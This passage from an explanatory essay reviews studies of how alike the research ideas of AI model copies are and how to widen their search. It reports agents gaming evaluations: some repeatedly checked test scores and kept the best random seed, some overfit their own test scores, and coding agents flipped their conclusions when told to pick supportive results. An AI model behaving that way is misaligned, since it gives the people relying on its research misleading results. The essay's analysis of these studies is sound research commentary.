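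GPT-5.4 did better on the citation score, which is based on how often other researchers cited the 20 human papers most similar to an idea. Its ideas scored about the same as human follow-on papers. However, this score is a weak guide to an idea's importance. When Tang and Yang tested the score on human papers, its correlation with the papers' own citations was about 0.16.

Some people who build research agents have noticed the same narrowness. Ha (2026) writes in *The Agentic Scientist* that fully autonomous agents have "a limited ideation radius" and tend to search by making small improvements to what they already have.

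### Ten models instead of one

Copies that start from different papers have different contexts, which should make their ideas more varied. Bisht and colleagues tested what happens when every model starts from the same paper. They had 12 leading models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI read each of 102 papers, 50 on AI for materials science and 52 on biology, and propose ten hypotheses that would extend it.

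| | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hypotheses from one model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Similarity of hypotheses from different providers | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Effective number of distinct hypotheses, ten from one model | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Effective number of distinct hypotheses, one each from ten models | 3.6 | 3.1 |

Similarity here is 1 minus the cosine distance. By this measure, ten copies of one model would contribute about three distinct hypotheses in total, and using ten different models instead would add less than one more.

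These numbers partly reflect the task, since ten hypotheses about the same battery material will share many words however original they are. Ten human scientists who read the same paper might also propose fewer than ten distinct hypotheses. The difference between using one model and using several is more informative, because both are tested on the same subject. The similarities in this test are not comparable with Tang and Yang's distances, which cover whole research areas and come from a different embedding model.

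Bisht and colleagues call the test the "hypothesis hivemind", after the "artificial hivemind" of Jiang and colleagues (2025). Jiang and colleagues reported that, when answering open-ended questions, a single model repeats itself and models from different companies give similar answers.

Models from different companies may be similar because they learn from much of the same text and because their raters prefer similar answers. Companies also sometimes train one model on another's output. Bisht and colleagues cite an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2026) in which a model learned another's bias from only number sequences the other had generated. As more internet text comes from AI, models may also become more alike without anyone intending it.

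A company that wants more ideas than its copies produce therefore cannot expect many more by buying access to a competitor's model. Even a small gain could matter if the extra hypothesis is the one that works. An average also barely reflects the rarest ideas, where two models might differ most.

### Models that think before they answer

Some recent models reason at length before they answer, which could help them move past their first idea. The survey by Bao and colleagues included 19 ordinary chat models, five reasoning models and two "deep research" systems that search the web. The researchers gave each one the background to a paper and the puzzle it addressed, but withheld the paper's hypotheses and removed any background text that revealed them.

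The chat models' hypotheses were very similar to each other. The reasoning models' hypotheses differed more, both from each other and from those of chat models and people. Model size did not fully explain the difference. Bao and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may consider a problem from several perspectives before choosing an answer.

This is the best evidence that copies' ideas may become more varied as models improve, but most of it compares different models rather than repeated samples from one. A reasoning model might find an unusual hypothesis but find the same one every time. Bisht and colleagues sampled each model repeatedly and found much repetition, even in leading models of 2026.

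People occasionally propose a null hypothesis, such as that a treatment has no effect or that two things are unrelated. Every model in the survey did this less often, including those that used reasoning and those that could search the web. Bao and colleagues think this is because scientists rarely publish such hypotheses, so the models rarely see them. In a research company, copies might all try to improve a standard technique without any of them asking whether it works.

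### Twenty analyses of the same data

Copies seem to vary more when they can choose how to answer a given question. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran two coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, 20 times each with the same prompt. Each run investigated whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits, a question that 73 human research teams had already studied with identical data. No run had any memory of the others.

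Each agent planned its research, wrote the code and drew a conclusion. Claude Code's 20 runs produced 1,058 statistical estimates and Codex's produced 359, while a random sample of 20 human teams produced 342. To compare them, Alizadeh and colleagues recorded 174 possible choices, such as which countries to include and which statistical method to use. They measured the similarity of two analyses as

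choices in common / choices made in either analysis

If two analyses each make ten choices and share seven of them, their similarity is 7/13, or about 0.54.

| Analyses compared | Median similarity |
|---|---|
| Two by human teams | About 0.45 |
| Two by Claude Code | About 0.45 |
| Two by Codex | 0.70 |
| One by Claude Code, one by Codex | 0.55 |
| One by a human team, one by Claude Code | 0.38 |
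| One by a human team, one by Codex | 0.45 |

By this measure, copies of Claude Code varied as much as different human teams did, while copies of Codex varied much less. Alizadeh and colleagues still describe Codex as matching human diversity, because it produced about as many analyses as the human teams.

The figure for Claude Code may overstate how much each extra copy adds. Its average run tried 53 analyses, compared with about 17 for a human team. If every copy tried the same 53 very different analyses, the average similarity would be low, but the second copy would add nothing new. A company would need to know how many of one run's analyses are missing from the others.

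Both agents also repeated certain choices across runs. Every plan by either agent included a comparison of immigration data sources, which no human plan mentioned. Codex used ordinary least squares, a basic statistical method, in 95% of its runs. Claude Code's main analysis usually included both the number of immigrants already in a country and the number arriving, a combination none of the sampled human teams used.

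Runs that used different methods still tended to reach the same conclusion. Eighteen of Claude Code's 20 runs concluded that the data did not support the hypothesis. The researchers then told the agents to try different defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. After this instruction, 18 of 20 Claude Code runs concluded that the data did support it, although the estimates had barely changed. Codex was less affected, with supportive conclusions rising from three runs to five.

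Runs that start identically can also end very differently. In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five award-winning AI papers from 2025, removed each paper's new method but kept its data and tests, and asked a GPT-5 agent to find its own method. The agent tried each problem three times. Only one of the 15 attempts beat the older methods that came with the papers, and it also beat the new method from the original paper. The other two attempts at the same problem did not beat even the older methods. The agent may have had different ideas in each attempt, or it may have carried out similar ideas badly in some of them. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that the agent was overconfident in weak hypotheses and managed its time poorly.

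### A society of 936 agents

In the largest field test so far, agents were much better at checking ideas than at introducing new ones. *A Society of AI Scientists* describes this test, a 12-week project in which 936 agents wrote 936 studies with code and data. Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors released the paper on 19 November 2026, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 036*. Schmidgall also helped to create AgentRxiv, the shared archive that let groups of agents build on each other's papers.

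The main findings come from *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026). The agents worked in 35 laboratories, and about two-thirds of them used Claude models. People provided the hardware, budgets and research topics but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers. The agents shared a server for their studies and exchanged about 9,500 messages. Most of their experiments used language models with no more than 14 billion weights.

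The agents' most popular topic was continual learning, which means training a model on new tasks without making it forget old ones. The project's researchers compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 human papers on the same topic from leading conferences.

| | Agents' studies | Human conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
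| Proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one | 11% | 76% |

In most of their studies, the agents diagnosed a problem in a test they had built themselves but did not solve it. When agents and people investigated the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use.

However, conferences select papers partly for novelty, and the agents' studies did not have to pass that test. A comparison with ordinary human preprints found a much smaller difference. Two Gemini models rated 202 of the agents' studies and 202 matching human papers without being told who wrote them. On a ten-point scale, the agents' studies scored 0.39 points lower for novelty and about two points higher for rigour.

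AI ratings of novelty are not very reliable, though. When Bao and colleagues asked three other AI systems to rate hypotheses, the correlation with scientists' ratings was never above 0.35, and the systems gave most hypotheses similar scores. Such ratings could make a large difference in novelty look small. The true gap between the agents and typical human researchers probably lies between the two comparisons.

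The project's incentives may also have contributed. The agents received as much credit for negative results as for positive ones, which is good for honesty but gives an agent less reason to keep working until it finds a solution. Only 22.6% of their studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

Maier reports that in controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores explored less and converged on an early leader. Human data scientists did much the same in Brackbill and Centola's competitions when the leaderboard covered the whole group.

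### Two proofs in one day

Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that in July 2026, two groups of cryptographers used the same model to answer the same open question and submitted their papers on the same day. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, had both heard the question at a talk in Berkeley earlier that month. Sahai worked on it with Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara. Neither group knew about the other's work.

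The question was about unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop someone from turning one encrypted message into two that can both be read later with the key. Known methods were either inefficient or secure only under certain assumptions. Both groups proved that an efficient method can be secure without those assumptions.

Both used OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, but in different ways. Ragavan let it work for two hours at a time, then checked its progress and redirected it when necessary. Ananth and Sahai used a system built at Los Angeles that helps models propose and criticise solutions. Both papers credited the model with the main ideas. Ananth and Sahai submitted theirs at 10:35 am, and Ragavan followed three hours and 18 minutes later.

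Different instructions and tools did not prevent the duplication. The groups had chosen the same question, and the model could answer it in both settings. If they had been two teams in one company, the second proof would have been useful mainly as a check on the first.

Several things weaken this case as evidence that copies think alike. Human researchers also sometimes make the same discovery at the same time, especially when a problem has become easier to solve. Both groups started soon after the same talk and used a newly released model, which helps explain the timing. Reporters are also more likely to notice two groups that reach the same result than two that use the same model and get different results.

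Such collisions may become common because so many people ask the same models the same questions. Ananth told Scientific American that when someone mentions an open problem, researchers now first check whether GPT can solve it.

The model had also repeated earlier human work. Shortly before posting the paper, Ananth realised that the first encryption scheme the model had proposed looked familiar. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and several collaborators had published essentially the same scheme earlier that year, so the new contribution was the proof that it was more secure than they had shown. A search of recent papers could have found Broadbent's scheme but not the rival proof, because neither new paper was public when Yao-Ting Lin, a student of Ananth's and a friend of Ragavan's, noticed that the two overlapped.

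## Does a narrow search give worse results, and can it be widened?

A search that keeps to a few similar ideas gives worse results only if there are better ideas elsewhere. Tang and Yang conclude that current AI research agents are better suited to elaborating nearby ideas than to exploring broadly, but some problems may need only elaboration. Two Anthropic studies tested whether variety helps automated alignment researchers (AARs), agents that propose, run and revise experiments on making AI systems behave as intended. Giving the agents varied directions helped a great deal in the April 2026 study, but variety made no clear difference in the August 2026 study.

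### Nine agents on one problem

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave teams of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of weak-to-strong supervision. A weak model labels a set of examples and makes many mistakes. The agents have to use those labels to train a stronger model, aiming for it to perform as well as it would with correct labels. The problem stands in for a future in which people must supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main experiment, the models judged which of two chatbot answers was better.

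The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (trained model's score − weak model's score) / (score with correct labels − weak model's score)

Suppose the weak model is right 60% of the time, and the strong model is right 80% of the time after training on correct labels. A method that gets the strong model to 70% has a PGR of 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, which would be 64.6% accuracy in this example. The agents reached 0.97, or 79.4%, within five days. Their combined 800 hours of work cost about $18,000.

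The agents worked in separate computing environments, but they posted findings on a shared forum and could download each other's code. Wen and colleagues compared a team in which each agent received a different, loosely described research direction with a team that received none. Claude sorted every idea into one of 11 families of methods. The researchers then measured the variety of ideas at each moment as the entropy of the families' shares, which is 0 bits if all nine agents work on the same family and about 3.2 bits if they all work on different ones. The team without directions soon concentrated on a few families, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with directions stayed varied, improved faster and ended with a higher PGR.

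Keeping the directions vague seems to have helped. In earlier trials, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and the agents did much worse with them. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training. Many of the ideas also sounded sensible but did not work, and agents that had committed to one kept working on it after the first bad results, when they would otherwise have changed direction.

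The PGR of 0.97 is probably too high, because the agents could check their scores on the test data as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many random seeds, kept the version with the best test score and used it to train the next generation. Still, the best method also worked on new mathematics and coding data, although another successful method failed on coding.

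Wen and colleagues then tried a method with a PGR of 0.78 on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It raised the score by only 0.5 points, which could be noise. The method works only if the strong model already has fairly clear preferences between answers, and its preferences were too weak on the production data. The researchers suspect that a better way of eliciting those preferences might have worked. Assigning directions had helped the agents find methods that did well on one dataset, but it did not ensure that the methods would work elsewhere.

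### Five agents on each of ten problems

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise). Each method had about 30 minutes of training time on one chip. Its score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that it closed, averaged over three to five tests. The average was zero if any test showed no improvement.

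Most teams settled on one kind of method. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals used self-distillation, which here means training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Yet the scores kept rising, and the best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. The humans had up to eight hours for each idea but could not test and revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

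Chen and colleagues report no correlation between how broadly the teams explored and how well they did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, partly because they tracked each team's best score so far, which can never fall and so would rise during a run whether or not variety helped. The teams also made about 80% of their progress in the first quarter of a run, before their ideas had narrowed further. That does not prove that variety caused the progress, since early improvements are usually the easiest.

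A more direct test used 21 teams working on jailbreaks. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea shared by all five agents, and seven received a different idea for each agent. The teams with five ideas started with an entropy of 1.9 bits, equivalent to using 3.7 families of methods equally, compared with 1.5 bits, or 2.8 families, for those with a shared idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run all three kinds of team were down to about 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families. Their scores were too close to separate, though the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead.

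Sharing results may have sped up this convergence, as it does in March's model, but it may also have helped the teams. In a test on sycophancy, a team with the usual shared forum closed 23.3% of the gap, while a team without it closed 17.1%. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, and they had seen larger differences than this between repeated runs of the same version.

### Why the results differ

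The two studies tested different kinds of variety. In the April study, the assigned directions kept the team varied throughout the search. In the August study, each agent had to try a specific human idea first but could then abandon it for anything that worked better, and a leaderboard showed what was working for the other agents. The August result shows that different starting points may not keep a team varied, but it doesn't show whether lasting variety would have helped.

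A narrow search also does little harm if the copies' favourite approach is the right one. The August agents read a survey of published research before they started, and problems such as sycophancy had known remedies. Chen and colleagues showed how much the choice of approach mattered by restricting what a team working on sycophancy could use.

| Methods allowed | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
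| Imitating example answers from public data | 6.0% |
| Imitating example answers, with freedom to create the data | 4.5% |
| The same, plus one form of self-distillation | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

The team that was limited to imitating answers but could create its own data proposed the most methods and still finished last. If the agents' habits had confined them to that approach, hundreds more attempts would not have made up for it. But when they were free to choose, they picked a better approach. In April, their preference for self-training seems to have helped them less. The published methods for the April problem had also recovered less than a quarter of the gap, so the literature was a poorer guide.

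Chance may also explain part of the difference, because Wen and colleagues ran only one team with directions and one without. One lucky discovery can raise the scores of all nine agents that share a forum, so their results are not independent. The 21 teams in August give firmer evidence, but only about the kind of seeding they tested. The August agents also used a newer model, which may have been better at choosing where to start. Giving several of the August teams directions they had to keep would help separate these explanations.

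### Machine learning competitions

In *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*, Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) looked for a link between variety and success on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from the website Kaggle in which an agent has to build a model that makes accurate predictions from data. The researchers, most of them at Meta, analysed 11,000 attempts by agents using six different language models. They measured variety by the model architectures, such as decision trees or Transformers, in each agent's first five ideas.

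Agents with more varied ideas won more medals. Agents using the three strongest language models tried an average of 3.5 architectures in their first five ideas, compared with 2.8 for the rest. But a stronger language model may both produce more varied ideas and write better code, so this correlation does not show that variety causes success.

The researchers therefore ran a controlled test with one model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 of the competitions. They altered the usual prompts, which asked for different ideas, to ask for similar ones. The share of competitions in which an agent's five ideas used at most two architectures rose from 40% to 70%. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points with one search procedure and by 8.4 with another.

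About half of this drop came from two competitions that involved converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas kept trying to use a language model called T5, failed to get it working and ran out of time. The other agents sometimes failed with T5 as well, but they had also tried something else. Much of the benefit of variety came from having another approach when the agents couldn't get one to work, and this benefit may shrink as models get better at writing code. Audran-Reiss and colleagues still expect variety to remain useful, because the results of agents that can carry out any plan will depend more on which plans they consider.

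The test also only made varied agents narrower. It does not show that making them more varied than usual would win more medals.

### Identical agents that settle on different ideas

Copies that work alone can end up with different approaches. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran eight copies of one agent separately on the same programming problem. The copies' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100, and large gaps remained even after they had used much more computing power. The researchers asked a language model which submissions took similar approaches and used its answers to map them. The submissions fell into five regions, which the researchers call idea basins, and each run stayed mostly in one.

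Unlike Anthropic's agents, these copies could not see each other's results, so they had no common leader to follow. How much runs differ also depends on the difficulty of the problem. Cai and colleagues tested three small models on logic puzzles of increasing size. The results of repeated runs differed most when a model did about half as well as a specialised solver. Every run succeeded on very easy puzzles and failed in much the same way on very hard ones. Cai and colleagues expect runs to keep differing as models improve, because researchers usually work on problems at the edge of what they can do.

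Their method, fork-and-flush, uses these differences to get an agent out of a poor region:

- Four copies start from nothing, each with about 6% of the computing budget, and the one with the best score continues alone.
- After a third of the budget, four new copies receive all the leader's files but none of its conversation. They have to work out from the files what to try next. The best of them becomes the new leader.
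- The same thing happens again after two-thirds of the budget.

By these figures, the method uses more than half of its computing on copies that it discards, but it still did much better than the alternatives with the same total budget.

| Method | Average score on 13 tasks | Average score on 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| One long run | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Best of four shorter runs | 0.54 | – |
| One run with its conversation cleared | – | 0.55 |
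| Four copies that keep the conversation | – | 0.57 |
| Fork-and-flush | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Clearing the conversation and branching each helped, and combining them, called fork-and-flush, helped more. The researchers rescaled the scores on each task before averaging them, which can make small differences look large. On one task, the average result rose only from 72.59 with a single run to 72.81 with fork-and-flush, while on another it rose from 24.6 to 49.5. Fork-and-flush had the highest average on every task except one in cryptanalysis, where a single long run did best.

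A copy that starts fresh does not always try a new approach. In one run on a shape-packing puzzle, three of the four new copies stayed close to the leader's approach. The fourth copy's first submission moved 43 times as far across the map as a typical step. The run's final score was 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for single runs. The method therefore needs several copies and a reliable score for choosing between them.

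### When the score hides the narrowing

Many research scores are less reliable because they only approximate what the researcher wants. *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly edited programs for training or prompting small language models and kept each edit that raised a test score. Over 500 steps, the number of different kinds of change fell by 50 to 70%, although the edits looked as varied as ever because the agents kept changing different lines of code. On one task, the variety of changes, measured by entropy, fell from the equivalent of 5.8 equally common types to 3.3.

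As the agents' ideas narrowed, their scores became more misleading. After 300 steps, they had improved 2.0 to 2.6 times as much on the test they were trying to pass as on separate tests.

He and colleagues propose a three-part remedy. The agent draws several proposals at each step and favours the rarer types of change. It rejects any proposal that closely resembles one of the last 200 edits it accepted. Every ten steps, the program checks the score on a separate test and undoes recent edits if the agent's own score has risen much more.

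The first number in each table cell is the gain on the agent's own test, in percentage points, and the second is the approximate gain on separate tests. The random edits came from a pool that the model had proposed at the start.

| Task | Ordinary agent | Random edits | Agent with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 8.9 / 4.1 | 4.1 / 3.3 | 8.8 / 7.0 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 11.7 / 4.4 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 11.5 / 8.5 |
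| Writing prompts | 9.4 / 4.6 | 5.0 / 4.0 | 9.3 / 7.6 |

The ordinary agent did about twice as well as random edits on its own test but only slightly better on separate tests. The remedy raised the gains on separate tests by more than half and left the agent's own score almost unchanged. Most of the improvement came from the two parts that promote variety. They raised the share of the gain that carried over to separate tests from 44% to 71% without the regular check on a separate test, and adding that check raised it to 79%. The remedy also worked on tests that no part of the system had used.

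Some shortfall is natural, because the separate tests covered somewhat different skills. For example, the agent that worked on school mathematics also had to improve a model's answers to science questions. But the experiment suggests one reason variety did not track scores in the August study. Chen and colleagues compared variety with the score the agents were trying to raise, and He and colleagues' remedy also made little difference to that kind of score.

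### Comparing the remedies

Raising the temperature does not seem to widen a search. In experiments by Audran-Reiss and colleagues, it had no clear effect on how many medals the agents won. In He and colleagues' experiments, raising it from 0.7 to 1.2 made a difference no larger than the variation between runs.

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, found that raising the temperature could reduce variety of meaning. They had groups of three agents talk to each other for 200 to 1,000 rounds without a topic, task or score. The agents kept using new words, but what they said stayed close in meaning to their first few rounds. Raising Phi-4's temperature from 0 to 2 increased the number of different words about 36-fold but reduced the measured variety of meaning from 0.15 to 0.02.

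Kong and colleagues tried 13 interventions, including different personas, mixtures of models from different companies, larger groups, changes to the agents' memory and occasional outside disturbances. None reliably restored variety. Training a model to be more varied made separate conversations differ from each other, but largely because they broke down into different kinds of repetitive nonsense.

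These results may not carry over to research, though they are a better guide to how copies brainstorm among themselves. The agents had nothing to find out and received almost no new information, whereas an experiment can produce a surprising result that changes what an agent does next. Most of the comparisons also used only three conversations per condition, so they could have missed modest improvements.

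**Seeding** works best when it happens before the copies begin and its effect lasts. In *Beyond Parallel Sampling* (2026), copies searching for the answer to a question tend to start with almost the same query, so they find the same evidence and fail together. The remedy is to generate many possible first queries and give the copies the ones that differ most. This raised the success rate on questions that require several pieces of information by five to seven percentage points without extra computing. However, a search counted as successful if any copy found the answer, so a real user would still have to identify which copy was right.

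Copies that have already converged may be much harder to separate. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents tried to improve a language model through further training. Within the first hour, all four chose the same public dataset as their main source, although none had compared it with another dataset. They looked at only 43 of the 447 datasets available, and their later attempts to diversify failed. By the fourth day, every new version of the model included training done by all four agents.

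**Fresh context** preserves an agent's work but removes the reasoning that keeps it close to its earlier ideas. It does not change the model's preferences, so it helps only where small differences near the start can lead to different approaches. Shortening the conversation is not enough, since the agents in Cai and colleagues' experiments regularly replaced their histories with summaries and still stayed in their basins.

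**Roles and personas** have a mixed record. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) compared three ways of organising four agents that wrote fast code for graphics chips: working independently, sharing what they learned, and sharing while also having specialised research roles. Agents with roles produced the fastest code in all seven cases where any group succeeded. Sharing without roles was worse than working independently in two of the seven. But the experiment did not measure how varied the agents' directions were, so the roles may have helped by dividing the work sensibly rather than by producing new ideas.

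Detailed personas may widen a search more than a label such as "maverick" does. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization*, used a model to suggest research directions to 95 AI researchers. When the model had brief profiles, the similarity between each suggestion and its nearest neighbour averaged 0.704. It fell to 0.663 when the model used detailed profiles of each person's past work, tools and unsolved problems to generate several ideas and picked the one that suited the person best. Penalising ideas that overlapped with those already chosen for others lowered it to 0.608, and the ideas suited the researchers almost as well. The study did not test whether the ideas led to better research. A company could give such profiles to copies of a model, but the variety would come from real people with different careers.

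**Mixing models** has less evidence behind it than its popularity suggests. It did not restore variety in the conversations Kong and colleagues studied, and it added little to the range of hypotheses in Bisht and colleagues' test. A mixed team also can't use the forms of sharing that require matching weights.

**Novelty filters** reject proposals that are too familiar. They can compare a proposal with the group's recent work, as He and colleagues' method does, or with everything published. Chen and colleagues tried the second kind on two problems. Their agents could train a method only if another model judged that researchers would find it surprising, but an agent could keep submitting proposals until one passed.

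The filter raised AI judges' novelty rating of the winning method from 39 to 64 out of 100 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. Human researchers' ideas averaged 36 and 41, respectively. So the agents could produce less familiar methods than they usually did, at least in the judges' opinion. Their scores on the tests they were trying to pass improved on sycophancy and stayed about the same on power seeking.

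In broader audits, another AI held long conversations with the trained models to provoke bad behaviour. The novel method for power seeking was much safer than the one from the ordinary search. The novel method for sycophancy had a higher test score than the ordinary one, but in the audits it did worse and was barely better than no training.

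## How narrow is AI research by humans?

The variety a company loses by staffing its research with copies of one model depends on how varied its human researchers would have been. Human AI researchers also crowd into popular topics. Two large studies looked at their papers. One found that diversity stopped growing in about 2017, and the other found that attention became more concentrated at about the same time.

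### Topics and keywords

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, analysed AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv up to August 2020. An algorithm found more than 550 usable topics by grouping words that often appear together. The researchers then measured diversity in three ways. Balance is how evenly the papers divide among the topics. The Weitzman measure adds up how different the topics are from each other and ignores how many papers each one has. The Rao–Stirling measure combines the two:

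Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is topic i's share of the research, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between topics i and j, which is small if they often appear in the same papers. The sum covers every ordered pair of topics. For example, two topics at a distance of 1 score 0.5 if they have equal shares, but only 0.18 if one has 90% of the research.

Balance and Rao–Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning (neural networks with many layers) spread to new problems, then levelled off from 2017. The Weitzman measure changed more smoothly and began to rise earlier. When Klinger and colleagues changed how they chose papers and topics, diversity usually still stagnated and sometimes fell.

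They also compared random samples of 1,000 papers with and without company authors. The company samples were less diverse by every measure. Companies concentrated on language, computer vision, recommendation systems and the hardware for deep learning, and did less work on health, ethics and other AI methods. The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Companies were clearly narrower in only five of 18 versions of an analysis that covered 188 organisations and allowed for how much each published. Some of the narrowest organisations were leading universities, including MIT and Stanford.

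Company papers were also more influential, averaging 26 citations compared with 14 for other papers. They still received about twice as many after the researchers accounted for topic and year of publication.

Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, studied 7.2 million computer-science papers from 1990 to 2025. They picked the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract and counted how many papers used each keyword every year. They then calculated the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

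G = 2Σ(i·xᵢ) / (nΣxᵢ) − (n + 1)/n

The n keywords are ordered from least to most common, and xᵢ is the number of papers that use keyword i. If four keywords each appear in ten papers, G is 0. If one appears in 37 papers and the other three in one each, G is about 0.68.

The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 within eight years. Over the same period, AI's share of computer-science papers grew from 40% to over 55%, so part of the rise may come from computer scientists moving into AI rather than from AI research becoming narrower. New keywords can also raise the coefficient. If a fifth keyword with one paper joins four with ten each, the coefficient rises from 0 to 0.18, even though the field now covers more topics.

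### After a breakthrough

Lu and colleagues also tracked when ideas emerged and died out, treating each noun as an idea. A noun counts as established if it appears in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without that status. The share of new ideas jumped and later declined twice, first after AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012, and again after the Transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models.

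The number of active ideas grew quickly after each breakthrough, levelled off and then fell below the expected ceiling. The fall was modest after AlexNet and severe after the Transformer. Another fall seems to have begun since large language models arrived, but Lu and colleagues acknowledge it is too early to be sure. They argue that bigger breakthroughs draw in a larger share of researchers and so use up the variety of ideas that the next breakthrough would come from.

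So few cycles are weak evidence for that conclusion. Nouns are also an imperfect measure of ideas. "Transformer" was already a word in electrical engineering, so its new meaning might not count as a new idea, while the name of a minor dataset could. Still, any noun is more likely to appear in ten papers as the literature grows, so growth alone would not explain the falls.

Lu and colleagues assigned researchers to AI, systems or theory each year, according to the subfield of most of their papers that year. Of 918,862 changes of subfield, 54% were moves into AI. At most 46% were moves out of AI, so there were at least 70,000 more moves in than out. Lu and colleagues describe the typical migrant as mid-career, but the probability of moving into AI peaked about 32 years after a researcher's first paper, which is late in most careers. Some of AI's new researchers therefore bring decades of experience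 in another subject.

Peer reviewers' average confidence in their judgments fell from 3.9 to 2.9 out of 5 between 2017 and 2025. Lu and colleagues suggest that many reviewers are new to AI, or receive papers that use AI methods outside their expertise. The trend is hard to interpret because nearly all the reviews from before 2021 come from one conference, while the later ones come from many.

Some conferences now require people who submit more papers to review more. Lu and colleagues simulated this rule with 100 scientists, five of whom submitted ten times as many papers as the others. Under the strongest version, the five would do about a third of the reviewing if papers were assigned without regard to topic. Accepted papers then clustered around these five scientists' interests. The simulation assumes that reviewers prefer work like their own, and Lu and colleagues present it as an illustration,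 not a prediction.

### Scientists who use AI

AI may also be narrowing other sciences. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, leaving out computer science and mathematics. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier.

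As a group, however, papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues used embeddings to measure the distance from the centre of a batch of papers to the paper furthest from it. This distance was typically 4.6% shorter for papers that used AI. The measure depends on a single unusual paper in each batch, but research that used AI was also more concentrated on a measure based on entropy. Papers that built on the same AI-assisted study were 22% less likely to cite each other, and some covered nearly the same topics without citing each other.

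The best explanation Hao and colleagues found was that scientists use AI most where data are plentiful, which draws attention away from questions with little data. They could not establish that AI caused the narrowing, and most of the period they studied came before large language models. James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, co-wrote both this study and the one by Lu and colleagues, so the two are not fully independent.

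AI can also spread research across more topics. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gave biologists structures for many proteins that had no known structure. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on these proteins then grew by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. It found no similar shift yet in early drug development.

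### Why researchers crowd together

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's argument that shared accuracy benchmarks favour deep learning, because its scores improve reliably with more data and computing power. Rival methods, such as support vector machines, faded quickly after about 2014. If researchers need a record score to publish in top venues, improving a proven method is safer than inventing a new one.

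Researchers also compete on a small number of tests. According to *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), as many papers used the most popular 10% of language datasets as used the other 90%. *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012) had already criticized the field for focusing too much on a standard collection of datasets, so deep learning did not create this habit.

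**Hardware** can also determine which ideas succeed. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Most of the algorithms needed for deep neural networks existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications these networks require. Graphics chips, designed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at them. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

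Manufacturers now design chips specifically for neural networks, which makes unusual methods more expensive to try. Capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on these chips. A new generation of chips typically costs $30 million to $80 million to develop and takes two to three years, so manufacturers prefer methods that already have many users. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that this could keep researchers working on Transformers even if text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in steps, would eventually be better.

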